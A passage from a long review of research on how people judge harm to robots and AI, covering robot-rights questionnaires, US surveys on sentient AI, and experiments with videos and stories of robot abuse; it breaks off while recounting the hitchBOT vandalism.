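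The omission may have a statistical reason. A statement works best in a scale like this if it belongs clearly to one group, but physical violence appeared in the stories under five different prompts. A statement that nearly everyone accepts also does little to distinguish respondents. If Banks and Bowman tested a statement about damage, they could have dropped it for either reason. That would be sensible when building a six-part scale, but it would leave out the most widely shared idea about mistreating a robot.

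The authority statements also omit worship, but this matters less because anyone who would worship a robot would presumably also respect and admire it.

Many of the statements are also strong claims about what a robot is owed. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to kick Ray could still score near the bottom of the scale if they also think that Ray is no human's equal, should follow orders and can watch whatever it likes. A low score is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't see a robot as a moral patient, though a high score is good evidence that they do.

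### A questionnaire about rights

Mays, Cummings and Katz took a more political approach in a questionnaire published in 2024. The HRI Scale Database's *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale* lists its 30 statements. Nineteen concern whether robots should have rights, such as being able to form trade unions, serve on juries, have free time, adopt other robots and decide when they get turned off. Five concern robots as moral agents, with responsibilities such as behaving honestly and respecting human life. The remaining six concern whether it is acceptable to build robots that outperform people, for example by jumping higher.

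Banks and Bowman's statements are about "this robot" and mostly describe how people should treat it. The rights statements are about robots in general and mostly describe what society should allow them to do. Researchers would probably prefer Banks and Bowman's statements just after showing people a robot, and the rights statements when studying attitudes to legislation.

Neither questionnaire includes a statement that people shouldn't damage a robot. The rights questionnaire includes the idea that robots may sue "anyone who commits crimes against them", but someone could reject it because they think the owner should sue. A person could score low on both questionnaires and still want to stop a vandal from smashing Ray.

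### Protection from abuse

In two earlier surveys that did cover abuse, protection from it was one of the few rights people would give a robot. De Graaf and colleagues surveyed 439 people online: 200 in the United States in April 2020, then 97 in Europe and 142 in Asia in May 2021. Respondents rated how strongly they opposed or favoured each of 20 possible robot rights on a seven-point scale, including the right "not to be abused either physically or in any other way".

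Factor analysis divided nearly all the rights into two groups. The 13 "sociopolitical" rights, such as voting, owning property and crossing borders, had an average rating of 3.47, slightly below the midpoint of 4. The other group averaged 5.02 and included energy, updates, data processing, new capabilities, a fair trial and freedom from abuse.

De Graaf and colleagues conclude that about 80% of people agree that robots should receive energy and updates and should not suffer abuse. They had sorted respondents into three clusters by similarity of opinion, and the two clusters that favoured these rights on average contain about 78% of the sample. The 80% therefore seems to be the share of people in those two clusters, not the share who favoured protection from abuse in particular.

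The researchers suggest that respondents grouped abuse with energy and updates because they took it to mean damaging someone else's property. This could also explain why the right not to be "terminated indefinitely" belongs with the less popular sociopolitical rights. A rule against abuse would protect an owner's robot from vandals, but a rule against termination would stop the owner from scrapping a robot they no longer wanted.

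The right to a fair trial is harder to explain this way, because trying a robot doesn't protect anybody's property. But like energy and updates, it may seem a small concession. De Graaf and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have read some of the rights in this group as practical requirements. Most people would agree that a robot should have access to electricity, just as a car should have access to petrol.

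*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) reports a similar exception. Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, about 11 rights for future autonomous machines. These included the rights to sue, hold assets, have a nationality, keep information private and stay alive. At first, respondents opposed all of them except the right against cruel treatment and punishment. A later summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* describes support for even that right as weak.

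Lima and colleagues included this right because the researcher Kate Darling had proposed legal protection for social robots, arguing that people who are cruel to robots may become cruel to each other. Respondents may therefore have supported it for reasons other than the robot's sake.

The researchers also varied the wording. Some respondents read direct statements, such as "Robots should have the right to be paid for their work". Others read indirect ones, such as "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs", which drew more support for certain rights. The indirect statements limit what humans may do without mentioning rights, so they are closer to Banks's prompts, where the human was always the one acting. Some of the resistance to robot rights may therefore be a reaction to the word "right".

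Respondents then read one of several short messages correcting common misconceptions about legal rights. Support rose for all ten of the rights they had initially rejected, although for free speech and copyright it only moved towards neutral. The most effective message listed non-human entities, such as companies, that already have rights. Many respondents probably didn't hold firm opinions, since a few minutes of reading changed their answers. Lima and colleagues found similar patterns among 164 people chosen to resemble the United States population.

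### If the machine could feel

People might reject robot rights simply because they think robots feel nothing. De Graaf's respondents rated future robots at 5.77 out of 7 for their ability to interact with the world but only 2.67 for capacity for emotion. They also found pain, feelings and a conscience more convincing reasons to grant rights (4.62 on average) than memory, language and learning (3.73).

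Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,061 US adults how much the legal system protects the welfare of nine groups, and how much it should, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"). One group was AI that could feel pleasure and pain, "assuming its existence", so respondents didn't have to judge whether AI has feelings. They were also asked which groups include at least some "persons" and which should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases.

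| Group | Perceived protection now (0–100) | Desired protection (0–100) | Includes some "persons" | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Non-human animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| People living over 100 years from now | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

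On average, people wanted the law to protect sentient AI about twice as much as they thought it did. Respondents were rating the protection of something that may not exist yet, so this isn't quite a demand for reform. An average of 50 could mean most people wanted moderate protection, or that many had no idea and chose the middle of the scale.

Only about a third of respondents endorsed personhood or a right to sue for sentient AI, fewer than for any other group in the survey. Assuming that a machine has feelings therefore doesn't persuade most people to give it legal standing. Some respondents may have ignored the assumption, but the answers about animals suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Fewer than half endorsed personhood for any animals, although hardly anyone doubts that a dog feels pain.

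People were almost twice as likely to let corporations sue as to let sentient AI sue, even though they wanted slightly less protection for corporations. They probably know that companies go to court and can see why a business needs to. Refusing to let a robot sue is therefore weak evidence of indifference to it.

Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to endorse personhood. Martínez and Winter found no reliable political difference on the right to sue, and suggest that compassion plays a smaller part in that judgment. They also cite a survey of law professors at leading US law schools, in which only about 6% considered any artificially intelligent beings to be persons under the law.

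### Why the kind of machine matters

People feel differently about different kinds of robots and AI. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Ladak and colleagues asked 975 US residents how morally wrong it would be for someone to harm each of several real machines, and how much moral concern each machine deserves. They averaged the answers into a moral patiency score from 0 to 100.

Among the AI systems, the robot puppy Jennie scored highest, with 36, and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, scored lowest, with 18. A rock scored 12 and an adult human 95. The humanoid robot Sophia scored close to Jennie, followed by Spot, a four-legged industrial robot, and a self-driving Tesla, then ChatGPT and the other chatbots. The voice assistants Alexa and Siri and two game-playing programs scored below the chatbots.

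Respondents gave the Tesla more moral patiency than ChatGPT, although the study did not find that they credited it with more experience. This is surprising if people mainly consider what a machine can feel. Damaging a car can injure its passengers and cost its owner a great deal, which may explain the difference. The result for a river supports this reading. On average, people rated the river above every AI system for moral patiency, which they could do without thinking that it feels pain. When people call it wrong to harm an entity, they may be concerned about whoever depends on it.

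The kind of machine mattered more in the 2025 study than body type did in the stories Banks compared, perhaps because the study's machines differ in purpose, price and abilities as well as shape.

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) varied the features of artificial beings separately to test which ones affect how wrong people think it is to harm them. It used a conjoint experiment, a method from market research in which people choose between products with randomly varied features. Each of 1,163 US participants saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings" and chose the one in each pair that would be "more morally wrong" to harm. For each participant, the descriptions varied on seven features drawn from a list of 11.

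Because the features varied at random, their effects are easy to calculate. For moral judgment, for example, the effect is

P(chosen | acts on moral judgments "to a great extent") − P(chosen | "not at all"),

averaged over all the other features the beings might have. This difference was 23.7 percentage points, the largest in the experiment. The corresponding effects for the other features were:

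- **Emotions:** 22.1 points for expressing them and 18.4 for recognising them in others
- **Cooperation with humans:** 17.6 points
- **A humanlike body:** 15.9 points compared with no body, whereas a robot-like body added only 6.6
- **Trying to avoid damage:** 12.2 points
- **Human language:** 11.3 points
- **Autonomy:** 10.6 points
- **A complex program:** 9.1 points

Intelligence and having a social purpose also made harm seem worse.

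The result for moral judgment goes against the crude version of moral typecasting, which predicts that a being that acts on moral judgments will seem less open to harm. Trying to avoid damage had only about half the effect of moral judgment, even though it seems a more direct sign that a being can be hurt.

Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AI threatening and so extend the most concern to machines that show good intentions. If so, people hold machines to an unusual standard, since they object to someone kicking a kitten without first asking whether it acts on moral judgments.

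The experiment shows which AI people would rather protect, but not how much they want to protect any of them. The choices did not involve rights, and participants had to choose one being from each pair even if they saw nothing wrong with harming either. They could therefore strongly prefer the more moral machine while having very little concern for machines in general.

### The most recent national figures

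Most of these surveys took place before many people had talked with a fluent chatbot. The Sentience Institute, which researches social attitudes towards "digital minds", has tracked US opinion since 2021 through its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) presented results from the 2021 and 2023 waves, which had 3,500 responses in total. In *2025 End of Year Summary*, Pauketat (2026) reports that moral concern for AI welfare rose significantly between the two waves.

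A third wave in November and December 2024 surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). When asked whether sentient robots or AIs already exist, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. More people (35%) thought sentient AI is possible, and 40% weren't sure.

The belief that sentient AI exists doesn't seem to have spread in the preceding year or so. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reports that in an earlier AIMS survey, 20% of respondents thought some existing AI was sentient, and 10% thought ChatGPT was.

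Support for banning the development of sentient AI has grown more steadily:

| Year of survey | Support for a ban |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 58% |
| 2023 | 62% |
| 2024 | 66% |

These percentages leave out people who had no opinion. Some people may support a ban because they fear that sentient machines would harm humans, and others because they fear that humans would make the machines suffer. The trend therefore doesn't show whether Americans are becoming more or less sympathetic to machines.

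Few respondents had any experience of robot abuse to base their answers on. In the 2024 national sample, 4% had seen it in person and 13% had seen it in a video or other visual media. Only 29% said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, which is probably out of date. Pauketat notes that the institute ran another wave of the survey in 2025, but the summary does not include its results.

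Pauketat and colleagues also put the 2024 questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, using the website's option for a representative sample. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific users knew more about AI, and 64% had talked with an AI, but they showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. Only 57% supported the ban. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained just 4% of the gap in moral concern, so researchers can't easily correct for the gap.

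This affects much of the evidence about how people see robots. Banks recruited her writers through Prolific, and the legal survey, the conjoint experiment and the ratings of 26 entities also used Prolific participants. If the difference found in 2024 also applied in earlier years, those studies may understate how much Americans in general care about machines. It is less likely to have distorted comparisons within a study, such as the one between Jennie and the Roomba, but it could have.

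### Why someone might imagine mistreatment but oppose rights

The stories and the surveys conflict less than they first appear to. Many of the harm stories involve physical attacks, and protection from abuse is the right people are most clearly willing to grant robots. They tend to oppose giving robots votes, property and legal personhood. Those rights are closer to the subject of the fairness stories, whose writers had a prompt that mentioned equal rights.

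A person can also think that an act wrongs Ray without wanting a law against it. Breaking a promise to have lunch with a friend wrongs the friend, but hardly anyone thinks the friend should be able to sue. The hostess at the deli is rude at worst, and people don't generally have a legal right to politeness. So a writer could be sincerely indignant on Ray's behalf and still oppose every robot right in the surveys.

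A right would apply to all robots and bind everyone who deals with them, whereas giving Ray whatever it wants has few consequences in a story about one human and one robot. A hospital, for example, might need permission to switch off a faulty machine. De Graaf and colleagues point out that political rights could work very differently for beings that also had a right to copy themselves. A robot with both rights might win an election by making copies of itself that vote for it. Someone can worry about these consequences without thinking that robots lack feelings.

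Another difference is that the stories are about Ray, while the surveys mostly concern "robots" or "AI". The same person could sincerely give different answers about the two.

Some writers may have been pretending, since Banks had told them to imagine Ray as a victim. Martínez and Winter similarly told people to assume that an AI could feel, and about two thirds still didn't endorse personhood. This suggests that disbelief in robot feelings is only part of the reason people oppose robot rights.

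These explanations are hard to separate because the stories and the surveys come from different people. A researcher could collect both from the same people, randomly assigning half to write about Ray before answering questions about rights and half to write afterwards. The questions should include protection from cruelty, the right to vote, and a case in which an owner smashes an unwanted robot in private. If writing first made people object more to the smashing but didn't change their views on voting, that would suggest that imagining Ray as a victim increases sympathy for robots without making people want them as fellow citizens. If writing first changed none of the answers, the pretence explanation would look stronger, though a few sentences about Ray might be too little to change anyone's mind.

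## Experiments in which people watch or cause harm to a robot

Someone who opposes every robot right in a survey may still wince at seeing a person kick a robot. Researchers have looked for such reactions by showing people videos of robot abuse, describing it in short texts, or asking people to mistreat a robot themselves. Banks's writers had to invent the mistreatment, but in these experiments the researchers choose it, so they can measure how strongly participants react to it.

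### Three videos of abuse

In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Fan Yang and three colleagues recruited 201 people through Prolific and showed each person one of three online videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In the other two, people laugh at, kick and push a robot until it stumbles and falls. One of these robots is a fairly mechanical two-legged machine, and the other is a humanoid, the Unitree G1. Viewers rated how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they felt. They also said in their own words whether the treatment was acceptable and whether the law should protect robots.

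Average anger was about 1.1 points higher for each of the upright robots than for the spider. Viewers of the upright robots were also more willing to have a social relationship with the robot, such as accepting it as a buddy.

The viewers saw different acts as well as different bodies, so their reactions may not mean that people mind abuse more when the victim's body resembles their own. Tearing off legs is probably the most destructive of the three acts, so the spider video should have been the most upsetting. But people who laugh while they kick something look like bullies, whereas someone who removes legs one by one could be running an engineering test. Several viewers thought they were watching a test, including a person who "wondered how many legs it could lose and still move". To isolate the effect of the body, the same people would have to laugh at and kick all three robots.

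The earlier *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported other measurements. These evidently came from the same 201 people, since the ages, the split between men and women and the ratings of humanness all match. The earlier paper therefore adds detail but doesn't replicate the result.

| Average per viewer | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
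| Anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry facial expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The two upright robots didn't differ reliably in perceived humanness, so the study effectively compares two levels of it. Yang and colleagues write that both upright robots made viewers feel guiltier than the spider did, but by their figures the difference is statistically significant only for the two-legged robot.

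Software identified the facial expressions in webcam recordings. The two-legged robot, which drew the most angry expressions, also gave viewers the strongest spine-tingling sensations. This fits the "uncanny valley" hypothesis that nearly human figures unsettle people. The researchers suggest that an ambiguous body makes people more protective because they can't easily treat the abuse as violence against a person, an animal or an object. The facial data are weak support for this explanation. Viewers made an average of 0.16 angry expressions, so at least 84% made none, and a few expressive people could have produced the whole difference. Viewers' ratings of their own anger were almost the same for the two upright robots.

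### Similar anger, different reasons

Yang's team also examined whether moral outlook affects these reactions. Participants filled in a questionnaire on five of the moral foundations (all but liberty). The researchers took each person's average score for care and fairness, subtracted the average for loyalty, authority and purity, and called the result "progressivism". They split the sample at the median, 1.63, so someone who scored 1.5 points higher on care and fairness than on the other three still counted as low in progressivism.

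Moral outlook didn't reliably affect how angry people were or change the effect of the robot's body. More progressive viewers were somewhat more willing to be physically near the robot. The other differences were in how people explained themselves.

Most viewers of the spider video thought that morality didn't apply, regardless of how progressive they were. The less progressive viewers tended to say simply that the robot was a machine, while the more progressive ones were more likely to argue for that conclusion and to admit that they felt otherwise. One called the treatment morally acceptable but "still felt hurt seeing it". Both groups thought that property law protected robots enough.

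When the robots were upright, viewers low in progressivism talked about the people who kicked them. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" About 40% of the 68 people in this group supported some kind of legal protection, and some of them compared it to the protection animals have from mistreatment. Opponents often said that a robot is somebody's property. The more progressive viewers also condemned the abusers, with more anger and shame, but they tended to support legal protection only under future conditions, such as robots becoming sentient or joining households as family members.

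From this, the 2026 paper concludes that humanlike features determine whether people extend moral consideration to a robot, while moral foundations shape how they reason about it. The first claim is too strong, because some viewers felt bad for the spider, and the 2025 paper describes spider viewers who wanted rules against robot abuse because such abuse might teach people to "depersonalize" living beings. The second claim depends on the researchers' reading of the open answers, and apart from the split over legal protection, they don't report how many people gave each reason. The 2025 paper also describes the Unitree as a humanoid in one place and as a four-legged, animal-like robot in another, so its account of how viewers responded to that robot's form is harder to trust.

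### Insults in person

People watching a video can't intervene, and they know the damage is already done. In *This robot stinks!*, Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues (2017) put 80 people in the same room as the machine being mistreated. Small groups of participants imagined they had survived a shipwreck and chose five items to take on a life raft. Either a Nao, a small humanoid robot, or a laptop displaying a similar face then recorded their choices, always getting the third and fifth wrong and apologising.

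One member of each group was an actor working for the researchers. In half the groups he responded neutrally to the mistakes. In the others he rolled his eyes, spoke slowly and made remarks such as "This isn't hard to understand."

Participants perceived more mistreatment when the robot was insulted than when the laptop was, and they felt more sympathy for the robot. They also attributed more emotion to the insulted robot than to the robot that was treated neutrally. Both robots followed the same script, so the insults seem to have caused the difference.

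The robot's advantage over the laptop probably came from its gestures as well as its body. When the Nao apologised, it hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears, which a laptop can't do. The researchers also analysed the 80 participants' reactions as independent, but people watched the performances in groups, and one person's laugh or frown could have influenced the rest. With 20 people per condition, each average is based on only about half a dozen separate performances.

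### Shaking a robot that cries

The Radboud University announcement *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes a test by Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at the Dutch university, in which participants could either do a boring task or shake a robot. The longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds, they chose the boring task. The announcement gives no figures, so it isn't clear how many people changed their minds or how much of the task they accepted.

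Making people pay to act on their sympathy is a good idea because anyone can tick a box that says robots deserve kindness. But participants might also have paid to avoid the noise. Someone who stops shaking a robot because it shrieks may feel little more sympathy for it than for a smoke alarm. Using a robot that made an equally unpleasant sound that didn't resemble crying would help to separate the two motives.

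Two other findings suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. Wieringa found that people felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that showed distress, and people don't usually feel guilty about setting off an alarm. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* also mentions an earlier study in which people were less inclined to hit a small, bug-shaped robot with a hammer after reading a story about its personality and experiences. The robot didn't have to cry for the story to have this effect, which was similar to that of Ray's introductory speech.

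Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* describes a 2013 experiment in which 40 volunteers became physically agitated as they watched a robot choke and cry during abuse. People also become agitated when a character dies on screen, so this reaction doesn't show that the volunteers believed the robot was in pain. Guilt and hesitation don't show it either, so researchers have to ask participants what they believe about the victim.

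### Does harm make people see a mind?

In 2013, Ward and colleagues proposed that harming something can lead people to see a mind in it, an effect psychologists call the harm-made mind. Their participants read about a robot, a patient in a persistent vegetative state or a dead person. If someone intentionally harmed the victim, participants considered the victim more capable of feeling pain and went on to credit it with more of a mind in general. PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* (2013) reported the finding.

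The explanation comes from the theory of dyadic morality, in which people understand wrongdoing as an agent harming a patient. When people see an agent who intends harm but no obvious sufferer, they treat whatever the agent attacks as able to suffer.

In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), Wieringa, Müller and colleagues repeated the robot version of Ward's experiment twice, with 429 and then 677 people. Participants read about a Dr. Richardson who regularly either oils the circuits of a robot called George or stabs a scalpel into its sensors. The researchers also varied whether George could detect and show emotions, because Ward's robot had "surprising emotional capabilities" that might have inflated the original effect. Participants rated their agreement that George can feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

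| George's abilities | Experiment | Dr. Richardson oils George | Dr. Richardson stabs George |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects and shows emotions | 1 | 2.61 | 2.95 |
| Detects and shows emotions | 2 | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| No emotional abilities | 1 | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| No emotional abilities | 2 | 1.34 | 1.57 |

The stabbing raised the pain ratings in every row, and there was no reliable sign that the increase depended on George's emotional abilities. The effect was small, and much weaker than Ward and colleagues had reported. The stabbing made people less sure that George can't feel pain, but every average stayed well below the midpoint of 4, so the typical reader wasn't persuaded that George feels pain.

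Participants also rated George on 18 other mental capacities, such as fear and planning. Here, Wieringa and colleagues found two effects that point in opposite directions. They divided the total effect of harm on perceived mind into an indirect part, which works by raising the pain rating, and a direct part, which is whatever remains:

- **Experiment 1:** 0.13 (indirect) − 0.18 (direct) = −0.05
- **Experiment 2:** 0.20 (indirect) − 0.21 (direct) = −0.01

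The researchers suggest that people see more mind in George because it is a victim but also deny it a mind, perhaps to justify the harm or because they consider that it is only a robot. This would require the same reader to do both, and a more ordinary explanation fits the data equally well.

Harm may have slightly raised people's ratings of George's capacity for pain without changing what they thought about the rest of its mind. An analysis that compares people with equal pain ratings would still show a negative direct effect of harm if people differ in how generously they rate robots in general. For example, if two people both rate George's capacity for pain at 3 and only one of them read about the stabbing, the stabbing helped to push that person's rating up to 3. That person is therefore probably the less generous rater, and will tend to give George lower ratings for everything else.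 The negative direct effect would be just large enough to cancel the positive indirect one, so the total should be about zero. Neither of the totals Wieringa and colleagues found differs reliably from zero.

Other studies have found a broader effect. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) used pictures instead of text to test whether malicious treatment leads people to see more mind in the victim, an effect called the harm-made mind, or to deny the victim's humanness. Harm increased the mind people saw in the victim. There is fairly good evidence that harm slightly increases perceived pain, but the evidence for a wider change in perceived mind is mixed.

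### Robots sent to die in mines

Dr. Richardson has no good reason to stab George. But people often benefit from harmful treatment, which may give them a motive to think the victim can't suffer. Psychologists have studied this motive in people who eat meat. In one experiment, people considered kangaroos less capable of suffering when researchers labelled the kangaroos as food animals.

In *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues looked for a similar effect with robots. In the last of their six studies, 519 people imagined a near future with robots physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. They watched an AI-generated video of a very humanlike "robot" introducing itself. One group learned nothing more about the robots. A second group read that the robots work in places too dangerous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where radiation damages them and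 they die early. A third group read that the robots' parts wear out naturally until they die, so the researchers could check whether merely mentioning death changes people's opinions.

| Version of the story | Robots can comprehend harm (0–100) | Moral concern for robots (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 47 | 51 |
| Natural wear and eventual death | 49 | 49 |
| Death from dangerous work | 40 | 35 |

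Learning about the mines lowered both ratings, while natural death did not reliably change either. De Freitas and colleagues think that using a humanlike robot for such work makes people uncomfortable, and that people relieve this discomfort by denying that the robot understands what is happening to it.

The study didn't measure discomfort, and the participants weren't sending anyone to a mine or profiting from the ore. A less self-serving inference could produce the same ratings. Participants may assume that responsible engineers wouldn't send a robot to its death if it understood what that meant, and conclude that these robots don't understand. The robots in the story are described as mentally indistinguishable from humans, which should rule out that conclusion, but participants may trust their assumptions about engineers more than a sentence in a survey.

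The lower rating for comprehension also does not explain most of the loss of concern. Concern was 15.8 points lower in the mine story than in the version without further information, and the researchers' analysis attributes 4.2 of those points, about a quarter, to the change in perceived comprehension. When the mine story is compared with the version with natural wear, the share is about a third. Perhaps the rest arises because people take their cue from how society treats the robots, and care less about a machine that everyone else considers expendable.

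Denying a robot's humanity may also make people more willing to attack it. In *From Fiction to Friction*, presented at a conference, Ouellette (2025) reported more aggression towards food delivery robots when she described them in dehumanizing terms.

The harm-made mind and the motivated denial of mind can both be right because they apply to different situations. Dr. Richardson wants to hurt George, and Ward and colleagues found that unintentional harm didn't have the same effect. Whoever sends the robots into the mine wants the work done and accepts the damage, but doesn't aim to cause it. The studies also measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues counted contemplating one's own existence as one of the capacities for comprehending harm, but a dog can feel pain without being able to do that.

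A single experiment could test both ideas by varying the manager's motive in the mine story. One manager would send the robots in because a hospital needs the ore, and another because he enjoys watching them break. If both ideas are right, people should be more willing to believe that the robots suffer under the cruel manager, and less willing under the one supplying the hospital. The result would matter outside the laboratory because dangerous work is one of the main reasons people build robots, and far more robots are likely to wear out in useful jobs than to be abused by someone like Dr. Richardson.

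### The same attack on a human

None of these ratings shows how the abuse of a robot compares with the abuse of a person. Researchers can't hurt volunteers to make that comparison, but a 2019 video by the special-effects company Corridor Digital made it possible. The video appears to show men tormenting Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics, until Atlas fights back. The robot is a computer animation laid over a human actor, so the company also had footage of the men doing the same things to the actor.

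Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, cut both versions of the video into 16 clips. In 14 clips, the men insult, kick, obstruct or shoot the victim, and in the last two the victim retaliates. Participants saw either the human or the robot version and rated each clip on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required). The researchers excluded people who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic, which left 127 participants.

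Their average rating was 2.40 when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference wasn't significant, and the data rule out one much larger than a third of a point. With the excluded participants added back, abuse of the robot was rated slightly more acceptable, but that difference wasn't significant either.

Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that participants considered mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human. That conclusion is probably too strong, because no participant compared the two. A person who sees only the robot clips may judge them by the standards for treating machines, and "unacceptable" can describe both queue-jumping and assault. When Yang's team asked viewers of the spider video to compare it with the same treatment of an animal, nearly all of those low in progressivism drew a sharp distinction. If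 Bartneck and Keijsers had shown each person both versions, the ratings might well have differed.

Participants did see a robot's blows in retaliation as more abusive than a human's identical blows, so they gave the robot a lower average score, 2.99 against the human's 3.74. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves. They compare this with an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, in which slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to shut a robot in a closet despite its protests, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it. Adults in the surveys on robot rights similarly favoured protecting robots from cruelty but opposed letting them vote or own property.

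The two researchers also treat the difference in how viewers judged retaliation as evidence that viewers had humanized the robot in the earlier clips. The researchers reason that if viewers condemned abuse regardless of the victim, they would have condemned the human's and the robot's violence equally. But when the robot fights back, its victims are human, and viewers may be frightened of a machine that attacks people. Viewers could therefore object to the earlier bullying simply because it is bullying and still judge the robot's retaliation more harshly.

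### Judging the person who does the harm

The experiments with George give a better idea of what people are condemning. Participants considered it wrong to stab George. In both experiments, they considered it slightly more wrong when George could detect and show emotions than when it had no emotional abilities, but the difference wasn't reliable, even though they thought the emotional George was much more capable of pain. If people objected to the stabbing mainly because it hurts George, the difference should have been much clearer.

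Harm also changed people's opinion of Dr. Richardson far more than their opinion of George. In the first experiment, whether he oiled or stabbed George accounted for about 36% of the variation in how helpful and caring participants thought he was, but only 1% of the variation in George's perceived capacity for pain. In the second experiment, the figures were 22% and 2%.

In the first experiment, Dr. Richardson was the robot's caretaker and stabbed it out of envy towards its creator, an obvious indirect victim. People could therefore have disapproved because he damaged somebody else's robot. The second experiment largely removed this problem by making Dr. Richardson the creator, who was bored with maintaining his own invention. The average rating of the stabbing, on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), moved only from 2.33 to 2.72. Most of the disapproval therefore didn't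 depend on the envied colleague, though the researchers also changed other details of the story.

The remaining explanation is either concern for George itself or dislike of what the stabbing suggests about Dr. Richardson. Many viewers of the upright robots in Yang's videos clearly had the second reason. One said that the scene "seemed cruel, although it is still a machine, without feelings". This is coherent, because "cruel" can describe the attitude behind an act, and a person can have a cruel attitude towards something that can't suffer. Most of Wieringa's participants in the shaking research likewise agreed that robots should react realistically to mistreatment, so that people learn that violence isn't acceptable.

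The attacker's character doesn't fully explain these reactions. If people cared only about the attacker's attitude, participants should have found it as hard to bring themselves to shake a silent robot as a crying one, since the same person was doing the shaking. Participants may have judged themselves more harshly when the robot cried, but then the crying would matter because it made the robot seem like a victim. People appear to need some impression of suffering before they think badly of the attacker, even if they deny, when asked, that the robot suffered.

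### Imagined harm and felt anger

Banks compared the stories people wrote about the three Rays and found that the robot's body hardly affected which kinds of harm they imagined. In Yang's experiment, anger was higher for the robots that walk upright. These results are compatible, because Banks didn't measure how much the writers minded the harm.

The stories also came from people who had seen Ray introduce itself in a friendly voice, whichever body it had. The spider in Yang's video had no such introduction, so viewers saw little more than a mechanism losing legs, which may have made its body matter more. If Hexa, the spider-like Ray, had introduced itself before someone dismembered it, the gap in anger might have been smaller. The hammer study is consistent with this, since a short story about the robot made people hesitate.

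Banks's prompts required writers to present Ray as the target of harsh treatment, so most of the stories contain little about how that treatment affects the person responsible. Yang's viewers could decide who or what the scene was about, and many chose the attackers. Their choice is a reason to be cautious about reading the harm stories as evidence of direct concern for Ray, since a writer who describes a man putting Ray in a fire may mainly want to show what sort of man does that.

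### Harm that leaves the body intact

Almost all the harm in these experiments is physical, such as blows, cuts, shaking or the loss of limbs, and the main exceptions are insults. Yang's team suggests studying verbal degradation and social exclusion next. Researchers could also study harms like those in the corruption stories, such as erasing a robot's memory, feeding it false information or reprogramming it to do something it was never meant to do.

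People may react quite differently to the loss of a robot's information than to bodily damage, because many of the cues that trouble them would be missing. A kicked robot stumbles and struggles to get up, while one that has just lost ten years of memories might greet its owner cheerfully, as if they had never met.

Researchers could show people two scenes with the same robot and owner. In one, the owner kicks the robot over but does no lasting damage. In the other, he quietly deletes everything it has learned about the family it lives with. Participants would rate their anger at each act, then say which one harmed the robot more. If many of them were angrier about the kick but thought the deletion did more harm, anger would be a poor measure of how much harm people think a robot has suffered.

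## Reactions to real machines that were damaged or altered

People in an experiment know that a researcher wants their reaction, and Banks had told her writers what kind of treatment to imagine. The public reacted without being asked when a vandal tore a hitchhiking robot apart and when a company changed the behaviour of its chatbots overnight. But only people who felt strongly enough to post left a record, and their posts include jokes, sarcasm and bids for attention. These posts are good evidence that a reaction occurs, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

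### Apologies to hitchBOT

hitchBOT, a robot about the size of a five-year-old child, had a plastic bin for a body, pool noodles for limbs and a pair of rubber boots. It could talk but couldn't walk, so it depended on strangers for lifts. In 2014 it travelled more than 10,000 kilometres across Canada in 26 days without damage. A twin set out across the United States in July 2015. Two weeks later, someone in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms and left it in the street.

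The culprit's motive is unknown. Gulf News' *Hitchhiking can be dangerous, even for robots* suggests the damage may have been done either by teenagers who would otherwise have vandalised something else or by people who particularly dislike robots.

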